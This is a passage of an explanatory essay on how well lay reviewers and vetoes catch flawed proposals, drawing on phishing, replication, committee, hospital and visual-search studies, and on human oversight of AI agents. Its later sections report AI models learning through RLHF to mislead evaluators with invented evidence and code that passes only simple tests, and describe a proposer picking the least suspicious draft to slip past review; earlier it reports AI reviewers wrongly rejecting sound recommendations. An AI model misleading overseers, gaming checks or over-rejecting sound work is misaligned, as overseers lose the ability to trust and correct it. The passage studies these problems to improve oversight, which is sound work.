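Training might change people's threshold for refusing more than their ability to tell good from bad. In *Gone phishin'* (2016), Canfield said that one common training method may not make people better at telling the difference but probably makes them more cautious, and that caution may be more useful to encourage. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (2018), Canfield and Fischhoff likewise estimated that changing people's readiness to respond would bring a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell the difference.

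Whether that holds elsewhere depends on the stakes. Under the bell-curve model, and assuming 1% of emails are phishing, the 250 people in *Better Beware* were too trusting only if falling for a phishing email did more than about 80 times as much harm as rejecting a legitimate one. That ratio is plausible for a company that could lose its network because someone opened an attachment, but it would be a poor guide for someone reviewing proposals that are each worth a great deal if sound.

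Scores on tests like these may not predict what people do outside them. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the email task to people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Their detection ability was similar to the earlier group's, but it was unrelated to whether their computers had malicious files or had connected to malicious sites. The later analysis in *Better Beware* found that people who could better tell which of their answers were right were somewhat less likely to have malicious files. However, about 90% of these computers had at least one such file, so there were very few clean ones to compare them with.

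### Whether a proposal sounds right

A proposal is odd when it doesn't fit what the reviewer knows about how things usually go. Someone who knows nothing about accounting may still know that the finance department never asks for passwords. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults AI-written phishing emails that used details of their own jobs, and told them that the emails were simulated phishing. Participants found the emails more convincing when the details matched their roles and routines, and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague, or when a request came through an inappropriate channel. But all of the emails were phishing, so the experiment can't show how often sound requests look odd.

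Calling a proposal implausible is a judgement about the world rather than about custom, and psychologists have measured how accurate such judgements are. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known social-science findings had held up when other laboratories repeated the studies. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

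These percentages correspond to a d-prime of about 0.46 for the description alone and 0.88 with the strength of evidence. The conversion, 2·z(accuracy), assumes that half of the findings failed, that the bell curves for good and bad findings are equally wide, and that people made both kinds of mistake equally often.

The assumption of an even mixture is nearly exact, since 14 findings had replicated and 13 had not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. The assumption that mistakes were equally common in both directions is wrong, because participants tended to predict that findings would replicate. A biased reviewer must discriminate better to reach the same accuracy, so the estimates are somewhat low. But the correction is small. Even if participants had doubted only 15% of the findings that replicated,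 d-prime would have been about 0.54 without the evidence and 0.98 with it.

A reviewer with a d-prime of 0.46, which is weak, who refused only the most implausible proposals could catch about 12% of the flawed ones while refusing 5% of the sound ones. That likelihood ratio of 2.3 would still make the refusals worthwhile if 1% of proposals are flawed and L is 50 times B. Under the same assumptions, refusing a quarter of the sound proposals would catch about 41% of the flawed ones but lose more than it saved. Implausibility therefore works better as a reason to refuse a few absurd proposals than as a general filter.

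But these participants may not have been lay reviewers in the strict sense, because the researchers gave them short, plain-language descriptions of what each study had claimed, tested and found. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) points out that writing such descriptions takes experts, who are scarce. Laypeople who had to judge the original papers might do much worse.

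Plausibility may therefore be useful only after somebody has translated the proposal into terms the reviewer understands, and the translator can make nearly anything sound reasonable. If the proposer writes the summary, the reviewer is partly judging the proposer's prose. An organisation that wants to use plausibility as a sign should have someone else write the summary, ideally someone who gains nothing from approval, because Goldman's point about experts' interests applies to translators too.

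The subject matter probably helped as well, because social psychology is about how people behave, and everyone has a lifetime's experience of that. The owner of the SmartVault has no comparable experience of sequences of several hundred actuator movements, and may find them all equally strange. A more capable proposer can make absurdity a less reliable sign of error, because its most valuable proposals are the ones nobody else would have thought of. If 2% of a modest proposer's sound proposals look absurd and 20% of its flawed ones do, absurdity has a likelihood ratio of 10. If 20% of a far more capable proposer's proposals look absurd, whether sound or flawed, the ratio is 1 and absurdity is no evidence of a flaw.

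### Accounts of careful checking

A proposal often comes with a description of how carefully the proposer checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a long description of this kind made some AI reviewers more wary.

Chen and colleagues had five language models review 19 restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Every recommendation had a sound version, in which the restaurant met them all, and a flawed version, in which it broke exactly one. In the flawed version, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. Within each version, only the account that came with the recommendation varied. The models got no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, or a walkthrough with an added claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. In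 the flawed version, the requirement supposedly re-examined was the one the restaurant broke.

The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of the time they named the right requirement. Their treatment of sound recommendations varied more. When the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected 58% of sound recommendations that came without an account and 96% of those with the longest account. The rate rose from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma 3 and from 53% to 75% for MiniMax's M2.5. It rose much less for two Claude Opus models, now superseded, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and Chen and colleagues could not distinguish either trend from no change.

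Sound and flawed recommendations came with equally detailed accounts, so the detail could not help tell them apart. It still made the models reject more: averaged over all five, the false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%. Because d-prime stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, this was a change in the threshold for rejecting. The extra rejections prevented so few misses that, with half of the recommendations flawed, they would reduce total harm only if a miss did about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only 1% were flawed, a miss would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm.

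About 60% of the wrong rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described, and none did after Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews. Even with labels, Qwen3-Next's false rejection rate rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts grew longer. In some of the remaining rejections, the model counted a requirement as failed because no review had confirmed it. The model's confidence did not seem to indicate when it was wrong, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

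These results don't show how a reviewer would respond to an account that conceals a flaw. The evidence against each flawed recommendation was visible, so a model that read it didn't need to trust the account. But a lay reviewer has nothing on screen to contradict a false claim that something was checked, so extra suspicion could also catch more flaws. For a reviewer with a d-prime of 1, the same rise in false rejections, from 39% to 60%, would raise the catch rate from about 76% to 89%.

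A long account might not make people more suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested no human reviewers, and in Benk and Miller's experiment an explained recommendation made people readier to say that a theme was present. Since a long account can apparently sway different reviewers in different directions, an organisation could have them record a verdict before they read it. For AI reviewers that prove susceptible, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest removing or shortening the account before it reaches them and having a different model check its claims.

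## Combining warning signs and reviewers

A lay reviewer may have several warning signs, none of them reliable, and must decide how many have to be present before refusing a proposal. Suppose that two signs each appear in 50% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, and occur independently within each group. A reviewer who refuses when either sign is present catches 75% of flawed proposals (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) and blocks 19% of sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A reviewer who refuses only when both are present catches 25% and blocks 1%.

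The table adds a third sign of the same quality. The last column gives the net gain per thousand proposals if 1% are flawed and L is 50 times B.

| Refuse if the proposal has | h | f | Likelihood ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one sign considered | 50% | 10% | 5 | 151B |
| either of two signs | 75% | 19% | 3.9 | 187B |
| both of two signs | 25% | 1% | 25 | 115B |
| any of three signs | 88% | 27% | 3.2 | 169B |
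| at least two of three signs | 50% | 2.8% | 18 | 222B |
| all three signs | 13% | 0.1% | 125 | 62B |

With two signs, the "either" and "both" rules differ only in how they treat a proposal that has exactly one sign. Half of flawed proposals and 18% of sound ones have exactly one, a ratio of 2.8, so refusing such proposals is worthwhile once L is more than about 36B. If L is lower, the reviewer should refuse only when both signs are present. Looking at one sign and ignoring the other is never the best choice, because its net gain is the average of the net gains from the "either" and "both" rules.

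With three warning signs, a reviewer who vetoes a proposal only when at least two are present catches as many flawed proposals as a reviewer who uses a single sign, and blocks less than a third as many sound ones.

### Counting signs and weighing them

Real warning signs differ in strength, so counting them can mislead. In the phishing experiment by Winokur and colleagues, urgent language alone had a likelihood ratio of 6, while a generic greeting, a link and an attachment had a combined ratio of only about 2, assuming the signs are independent. The absence of a sign is also evidence, and a lack of urgent language multiplied the odds that an email was phishing by about 0.4.

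To weigh the signs properly, a reviewer adds up logarithms:

score = sum of log(h/f) for each sign present + sum of log((1 − h)/(1 − f)) for each sign absent,

where h and f are the rates for that sign. The reviewer refuses if the score is above the logarithm of the break-even ratio. If the signs are independent within each group and the rates are right, no other rule based on the same signs has a higher net gain.

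Suppose a reviewer has one strong sign with rates of 50% and 10%, plus two weaker ones with rates of 40% and 20%. At the stakes in the table, refusing on the strong sign alone gains 151B. Refusing when at least two of the three signs are present gains 129B, and refusing when at least one is present loses about 10B. Under the weighted rule, the reviewer refuses if the strong sign or both weak signs are present, and gains 155B. The weak signs therefore add only about 4B even when the reviewer uses them well, and a reviewer who just counts signs would do better to ignore the weak ones.

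### When the signs overlap

Warning signs often share a cause. A proposal to shut down a failing pump tonight may be urgent, unusual and hard to reverse, all because the pump is failing. Signs that share a cause occur together more often than independent signs that are equally common.

If the same two equal warning signs appear together in 40% of flawed proposals and 5% of sound ones, instead of 25% and 1%, the likelihood ratio for having both drops from 25 to 8. Refusing when either sign appears then gains about 152B, and refusing only when both appear gains about 150B, so the second sign adds almost nothing.

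Overlap can also reverse the best policy. The signs might still be independent among flawed proposals but nearly always coincide among sound ones, because most sound proposals that look alarming are true emergencies. If both signs appear in 9% of sound proposals, having both has a ratio of only 2.8, compared with 5 for one sign considered alone. Refusing on either sign then gains 266B, while refusing only when both are present gains 36B. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious when both signs are present would be blocking mainly emergencies.

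An organisation therefore has to count how often each combination of signs appears in flawed proposals and in sound ones. This soon becomes impractical, because five yes-or-no signs have 32 combinations and most organisations have few known flawed proposals. With so little data, a short list of signs with clearly different causes is probably safer than a long checklist.

### Requiring every approval, or only one

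The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar arithmetic to organisations. Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), compare two ways of arranging a pair of fallible people who screen projects. In a *hierarchy*, both must approve a project before it goes ahead. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one person rejects goes to the other. If each person independently approves a given kind of project with probability a, the chance that it goes ahead is

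a² in a hierarchy and a(2 − a) in a polyarchy.

For two reviewers with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a is 0.9 for sound projects and 0.5 for flawed ones. The hierarchy approves 81% of the sound projects and 25% of the flawed ones, while the polyarchy approves 99% and 75%. As long as reviewers sometimes make mistakes, the hierarchy rejects more sound projects than the polyarchy and accepts fewer flawed ones. Each person in a hierarchy has a veto, so the rule is equivalent to refusing a project when either of two warning signs appears.

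Sah and Stiglitz work out which arrangement is better by asking what to do when the two people disagree. In the notation used here, the hierarchy does better if

p·L·h·(1 − h) > (1 − p)·B·f·(1 − f),

which means that the projects on which the pair split would do more harm than good on average. With 1% of projects flawed, this again requires L to be more than about 36B. In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible ones. That may be right for firms choosing products, where a bad choice costs roughly what a good one earns, but it is a poor guide to proposals that could do 50 times as much harm as good.

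Combining layers of both kinds can reduce both errors at once. Suppose a project needs approval from either of two pairs, and both members of a pair must agree. These four reviewers catch 56% of flawed projects and block 3.6% of sound ones, compared with 50% and 10% for one person. Replacing each reviewer with a group of four that follows the same rule raises the catch rate to 65% and lowers the false rejection rate to 0.5%. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers would make the screening perfect, so the only limit is the cost of reviewing.

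That conclusion depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Lay reviewers who all go by the same warning signs probably make correlated mistakes, as advisors with a shared blind spot do.

### What happened in mutual funds

The theory is hard to test because few organisations know what would have happened to the projects they rejected. Mutual funds are an exception, since anyone can look up how a stock performed whether or not a fund bought it. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used analysts' descriptions to classify how 609 funds made decisions, and estimated their errors from more than 150,000 stock picks. Funds that required more of their managers to agree missed more good stocks, bought fewer bad ones and bought fewer stocks overall, as the theory predicts.

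Stock returns are close to random, so Csaszar reasons that an effect found there should also appear in easier settings. But the managers were professionals who could study the stocks, so the result supports the direction of the effect and is little help in estimating how many errors a layperson's veto would catch.

In an example from Csaszar, two reviewers who know nothing about 100 projects, 50 good and 50 bad, each approve half of them at random. If both must approve, 25 projects go ahead, and the reviewers miss 37.5 good projects and accept 12.5 bad ones. (Csaszar prints 43.75 and 6.25, which don't fit his own total of 25 approvals.) If one approval is enough, 75 projects go ahead, and the reviewers miss 12.5 good projects and accept 37.5 bad ones. Both rules produce 50 errors, so combining uninformed reviewers changes only the mix of errors.

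Real people may also judge differently once they are part of a group. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien had participants accept or reject images of a red circle. The circle's size and position determined whether accepting the image earned or lost a point. Some participants worked in pairs arranged as hierarchies or polyarchies. People who kept the same role changed how they judged, and made less effort when they clearly understood how to exploit the arrangement. When roles switched at random, behaviour didn't change.

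This slackening can cancel the benefit of a second veto. If each reviewer catches 50% of flawed proposals when working alone but only 30% when a colleague also reviews them, the two together catch 51%. The experiment suggests that rotating who reviews first might help. But people don't always relax when others share the responsibility. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which middle managers in steeper hierarchies forwarded fewer ideas, so the extra layers made them stricter.

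### Many people who can each say no

Several vetoes combine the same way several advisors' objections do, so false rejections build up quickly. If ten reviewers with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1 judge independently and any of them can block a proposal, they stop 99.9% of flawed proposals and 65% of sound ones. At the stakes used above, the ten reviewers lose 145B per thousand proposals, whereas one reviewer gains 151B.

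Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the opposite arrangement, in which any one of several well-meaning people can carry out an action alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The action happens too often because the person who most overrates it decides whether it goes ahead. With vetoes, the person who most underrates a proposal decides, so good proposals fail too often. Both problems can arise even when each person is unbiased, because the most extreme judgement prevails.

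A lone blocker who doesn't know what the others think has reason to worry, because at a base rate of 1% their own suspicion raises the chance of a flaw to 4.8%. If they then learn that the nine others all approve, the chance falls to about 0.025%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could act alone give weight to the judgement of the group, and the same applies to people who could block alone. The advice doesn't hold if the blocker has seen something the others couldn't, such as a threatening message from the proposer, because the others' approval is no evidence about it.

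Instead of giving everyone a veto, an organisation can require a certain number of approvals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study committees of n people in which at least k must approve. The chance of approval is

C(n, k)·aᵏ·(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + C(n, k + 1)·aᵏ⁺¹·(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + … + aⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. They find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should rise by less than the number of people added. A simple majority is best when the reviewers' two error rates are equal and an unscreened project would on average bring neither gain nor loss. The best requirement is higher than a majority if flawed projects do more total harm than sound ones do good, and reviewers are more likely to approve a flawed project than to reject a sound one.

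The ten reviewers above do best when a proposal needs eight approvals, so that three objections block it. They then catch 95% of flawed proposals, block 7% of sound ones and gain about 403B. If the organisation can't take away anyone's veto, members can raise their own thresholds for objecting. Under the bell-curve model, if each of the ten refuses only about 1% of sound proposals, together they block 10% of sound proposals and catch 81% of flawed ones. Both results still assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently.

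### Sending refusals to someone better

A referral is a polyarchy with unequal members. A proposal goes ahead if the lay reviewer approves it, and if the lay reviewer refuses it, it goes to an expert who can still approve it. Suppose the lay reviewer refuses 50% of flawed proposals (h = 0.5) and 10% of sound ones (f = 0.1), and the expert, who sees only those refused proposals, refuses 90% of the flawed ones (h = 0.9) and 5% of the sound ones (f = 0.05). Together they stop 45% of all flawed proposals (0.5 × 0.9) and 0.5% of all sound ones (0.1 × 0.05). The likelihood ratio rises from 5 for the lay reviewer alone to 90 for the two together.

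The expert never sees the proposals that the lay reviewer let through, so half of the flawed proposals still go ahead without an expert check. If experts were free, the organisation should send them every proposal. They would stop 90% of the flawed proposals and block 5% of the sound ones.

Referral makes sense when expert time is scarce. If 1% of 1,000 proposals are flawed, the expert receives 104 of them and stops 4.5 flawed ones on average. An expert who checked 104 proposals chosen at random would stop about 0.9. With L at 50B, sending everything to the expert is best if the time and delay of each check are worth less than about 0.2B. Between 0.2B and 0.66B, it is better to send only the proposals that the lay reviewer refuses. Above 0.66B, it is better to let the lay reviewer's refusals stand unchecked.

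A lay reviewer should refuse more readily when someone else will check the refusals, because a mistaken refusal then does less damage. If each check costs 0.5B, the reviewer does best under the bell-curve model by refusing 69% of flawed proposals and 21% of sound ones. If refusals were final, the best rates would be 54% and 12%.

All of this requires someone who can judge the proposal before the decision is due, and for some plans, such as the most complicated ones in the SmartVault, no such person exists. A second lay reviewer who uses the same warning signs will repeat the first one's refusal. One who overturns half of all refusals at random halves the pair's catch rate to 25% and its false rejection rate to 5%, which leaves the likelihood ratio at 5. An organisation should therefore give its experts a seeded test too, since a job title does not guarantee an h of 0.9.

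### Martha's Rule

English hospitals have a referral system of this kind, called Martha's Rule, which lets people without medical training ask for an expert check. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 aged 13. Patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The proposal is in effect to continue the current care, and a call refers that plan to a second team without stopping treatment. The callers may also know something the doctors don't, such as how the patient normally behaves.

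People made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the most recent detailed breakdown, covering the 13,481 calls up to that month. Of these, 4,336 (32%) concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating. After 574 of those calls, staff transferred the patient or referred them to specialists, and after another 1,930 they changed the treatment in some other way. About 19% of all calls led to a change in the care of a deteriorating patient.

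NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) counts 524 "potentially life-saving interventions" up to February, all of them transfers to enhanced care. That description may be too strong, because nobody knows how many of these patients would have died without the call. Only 238 of the 574 transfers recorded by March were to intensive care, high-dependency care or another enhanced level. Another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, 55 were to specialised centres, and 78 were classed as "other".

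The patient was acutely deteriorating in 60% of calls from staff, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients. This is a strict standard for counting an alarm as right, because another 3,340 calls raised clinical concerns such as delayed tests or medication problems. For a check that takes a review team some time, being right in 29% of cases could easily be good enough.

These figures do not give the catch rate, because hospitals record the calls people make but not the cases in which a patient deteriorated and nobody responded or called. In March 2026 there were 1,180 calls, against roughly 1.5 million hospital admissions in a typical month. If 32% of the calls were right and each concerned a different patient, they identified about 380 neglected cases. The catch rate would be about 50% if there were 750 such cases that month and 2.5% if there were 15,000. The false rejection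 rate is easier to bound, because even if every call was mistaken, there was fewer than one mistaken call per thousand admissions, although some wards had not yet introduced the scheme.

The hospitals already use an early warning score based on measurements such as heart rate and temperature, but the calls do seem to catch some cases it misses. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score would not have triggered a review, and 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Families have less reason to call when the score has already triggered a review, so the calls come disproportionately from cases the score missed. The 81% is therefore not the share of all deteriorating patients that the score misses.

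The share of calls that were right alarms has fallen as calls have increased. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) counted 5,583 calls, of which 41% were right alarms, and the later totals imply about 26% for the calls made after that. The number of right alarms rose from roughly 207 to 257 a month. People may have started calling with less suspicion, which would lower the share and raise the catch rate. But more hospitals joined in August 2025, which could also explain both changes.

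A three-year national evaluation of Martha's Rule began in July 2026. Researchers could estimate the catch rate by sampling patients who deteriorated without a timely response, whether or not anyone called for a review, and using records and interviews to count how many had someone call. The sample would need to include patients who recovered as well as those who died, since deaths alone would leave out many of the cases in which a call worked.

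## Rare errors, repeated approvals and proposals shaped to pass

A seeded test measures the catch rate only under the conditions of that test. In ordinary use, the same reviewers may catch a much smaller share of flawed proposals, because flaws are usually rarer, a reviewer may have just approved fifty other proposals, and whoever makes the proposals has had time to learn what gets approved.

### When flaws become rare

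In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect of rarity with a task like airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

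Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes what was in effect a seeded test. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed fewer when they read the same cases in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer.

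An overall base rate can hide how rare each kind of flaw is. If 1% of an organisation's proposals are flawed, but in twenty equally common ways, each kind of flaw turns up only once in 2,000 proposals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

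Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. People needed much more evidence when targets were rare. The shift was 1.8 in Hedges' g, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The change in d-prime, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was 0.13 and could easily have been zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the evidence needed, which suggests publication bias, so the true average shift is probably somewhat lower.

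A higher threshold can be correct when errors are rare. When the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the break-even ratio becomes 99 times as high, so a reviewer should refuse less readily. Under the bell-curve model, the best threshold rises by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) divided by d-prime, in standard deviations. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30%, which corresponds to a shift of only about 0.95 standard deviations. Unless the volunteers had a d-prime above 4.8, they raised their threshold by less than the formula recommends.

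How much such a shift reduces a veto's value depends on the stakes. Suppose a reviewer with a d-prime of 1 takes a test in which half of the proposals are flawed, and refuses 56% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. At work, where 1% are flawed, the reviewer's threshold rises by the same 0.95, so the catch rate falls to 21% and the false rejection rate to 3.6%. With L at 50 times B, the veto's gain falls only from about 83B to 71B per thousand proposals, because the reviewer blocks far fewer sound ones. With L at 100 times B, it falls from about 365B to 178B. A threshold that follows rarity alone can be much too high when the stakes are large, because the rarity of flawed proposals is no measure of how much harm each would do.

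People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. A lay reviewer who stops checking for warning signs would also get worse at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, an effect that might not show up in the visual search experiments.

These experiments could also overstate the problem, because many of them told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold with this feedback than without it. In some tasks the shift disappeared without feedback, and people sorting items into categories sometimes began to count more things as targets as real targets became rarer. Lay reviewers seldom find out whether they were right, so their thresholds may hold up better than the volunteers' did. But a reviewer who hears no complaints may take the silence as confirmation that everything was fine.

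Telling people they are missing a lot can lower the threshold again. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its d-prime was not significantly different.

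Adding known targets to the work may do better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among distorted Ls. A tenth of the displays contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when there were two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays.

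A seeded test can therefore raise the catch rate it measures, at least for flaws like the ones it contains. Airports in many countries run such tests continuously, using software that adds pictures of imaginary weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. An organisation that tests once and then stops would be relying on a catch rate that its reviewers may no longer reach.

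### When approvals pile up

A reviewer who sees one flawed proposal in a hundred approves many sound ones in between, and approving can become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large seeded test of people in this position. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use it in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not cause anything dangerous to run.

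Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They approved the other 800 commands that the check blocked. Giving these testers a second veto after the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

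Many of the testers could presumably have understood the command if they had read it carefully, so these are not catch rates for lay reviewers. The testers were also working on someone else's code, and might have been more careful if their own database had been at stake.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than it looks because each tester met only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But any resulting bias would have to be enormous to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

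The more serious limitation is that Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout the session, their d-prime fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, and a late refusal was only weak evidence that a prompt was harmful. But if they became readier to approve everything, and refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts by the end, their d-prime did not change. The remedy would differ, because people who have stopped reading need fewer prompts or a break, while people whose threshold for refusing is too high might respond to a reminder of what is at stake.

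The automated check probably blocks few harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the version in use at the time blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for individual commands. That figure isn't a catch rate either, because someone may reject a safe plan simply to ask for a different design. But it suggests that people who approve nearly all individual commands can still say no. They might think more carefully if they were asked fewer, larger questions in terms they can follow, although a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

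The timing of a seeded test also affects the refusal rate it measures. If people refuse 17% of dangerous commands during their first 50 prompts and 5% during the next 150, they refuse 8% over the whole session. A test that always placed its command near the start would measure about twice the rate for the whole session.

### Trying again until something passes

A refusal stops a flawed proposal only if the proposer gives up or repairs it. The proposer may instead reword it, leave the flaw in place and submit it again, as when someone takes a refused warrant application to another judge. If each attempt has the same independent chance h of being refused, the chance that k attempts all fail is

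hᵏ,

so a catch rate of 0.5 becomes 0.25 after two attempts and 0.125 after three.

Proposers can also resubmit sound proposals, and then the false rejection rate falls to fᵏ. The table shows the net gain per thousand proposals for a reviewer with h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, when 1% of proposals are flawed and L is 50 times B.

| Attempts | Catch rate | Net gain if all refused proposals come back | Net gain if only flawed ones do |
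|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 151B | 151B |
| 2 | 25% | 115B | 26B |
| 3 | 12.5% | 62B | −37B |

If everyone may try three times, the veto loses more than half of its value but is still worth having. It becomes harmful if honest proposers accept a refusal while the others persist. An organisation that allows resubmission should therefore make resubmitting just as easy for proposers who tend to accept a refusal.

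Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate how much repeated attempts help a flawed proposal pass. Rewording cannot remove every warning sign. If 20% of flawed proposals carry a sign that can't be hidden, such as an obviously irreversible action, three attempts reduce the catch rate from 50% to 24% instead of 12.5%. But if the reviewer explains each refusal, a proposer may learn which sign to remove, and a second attempt may be enough. Keeping earlier drafts helps, because a reviewer who sees that only the warning sign has been removed has a new reason for suspicion.

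A proposer that can predict the reviewer's reaction can write N versions of a flawed plan and submit only the one that looks least suspicious. If the prediction is accurate and each version has an independent chance h of being refused, the reviewer stops the plan only with probability hᴺ. If the plan passes, the records contain just one proposal and one approval. The system that runs the SmartVault works much like this.

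Selecting drafts for approval does not always make things worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how such selection makes language models more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, but their theorem applies to any unwanted feature. Suppose a system writes N drafts and submits the one with the highest approval score. Let g be 1 for a flawed draft and 0 for a sound one, and let U be the share of drafts that score no higher than a given draft. The share of flawed drafts then changes by

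N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flawed drafts tend to have high values of Uᴺ⁻¹. As N grows, only the drafts with the very best scores matter.

Suppose that 10% of all drafts are flawed, but 20% of the best-scoring tenth are. If flaws are spread evenly within that tenth and within the rest, choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts raises the chance of getting a flawed one from 10% to about 16%. If only 2% of the best-scoring tenth are flawed, choosing this way lowers the chance to about 5%. A reviewer who is right on average can still go wrong under strong selection, because a few flawed drafts may score higher than anything else. A test seeded with ordinary flawed proposals would miss this, since it would include few of the drafts that a determined search would find.

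### Proposers trained on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

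Training hardly improved the models' accuracy but made their mistakes more convincing. The evaluators caught 59.0% of wrong answers before training and 34.9% after it. With a different training signal, the catch rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8%, and for wrong programs it fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. The evaluators were not being lazy, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

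The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled those people tended to write.

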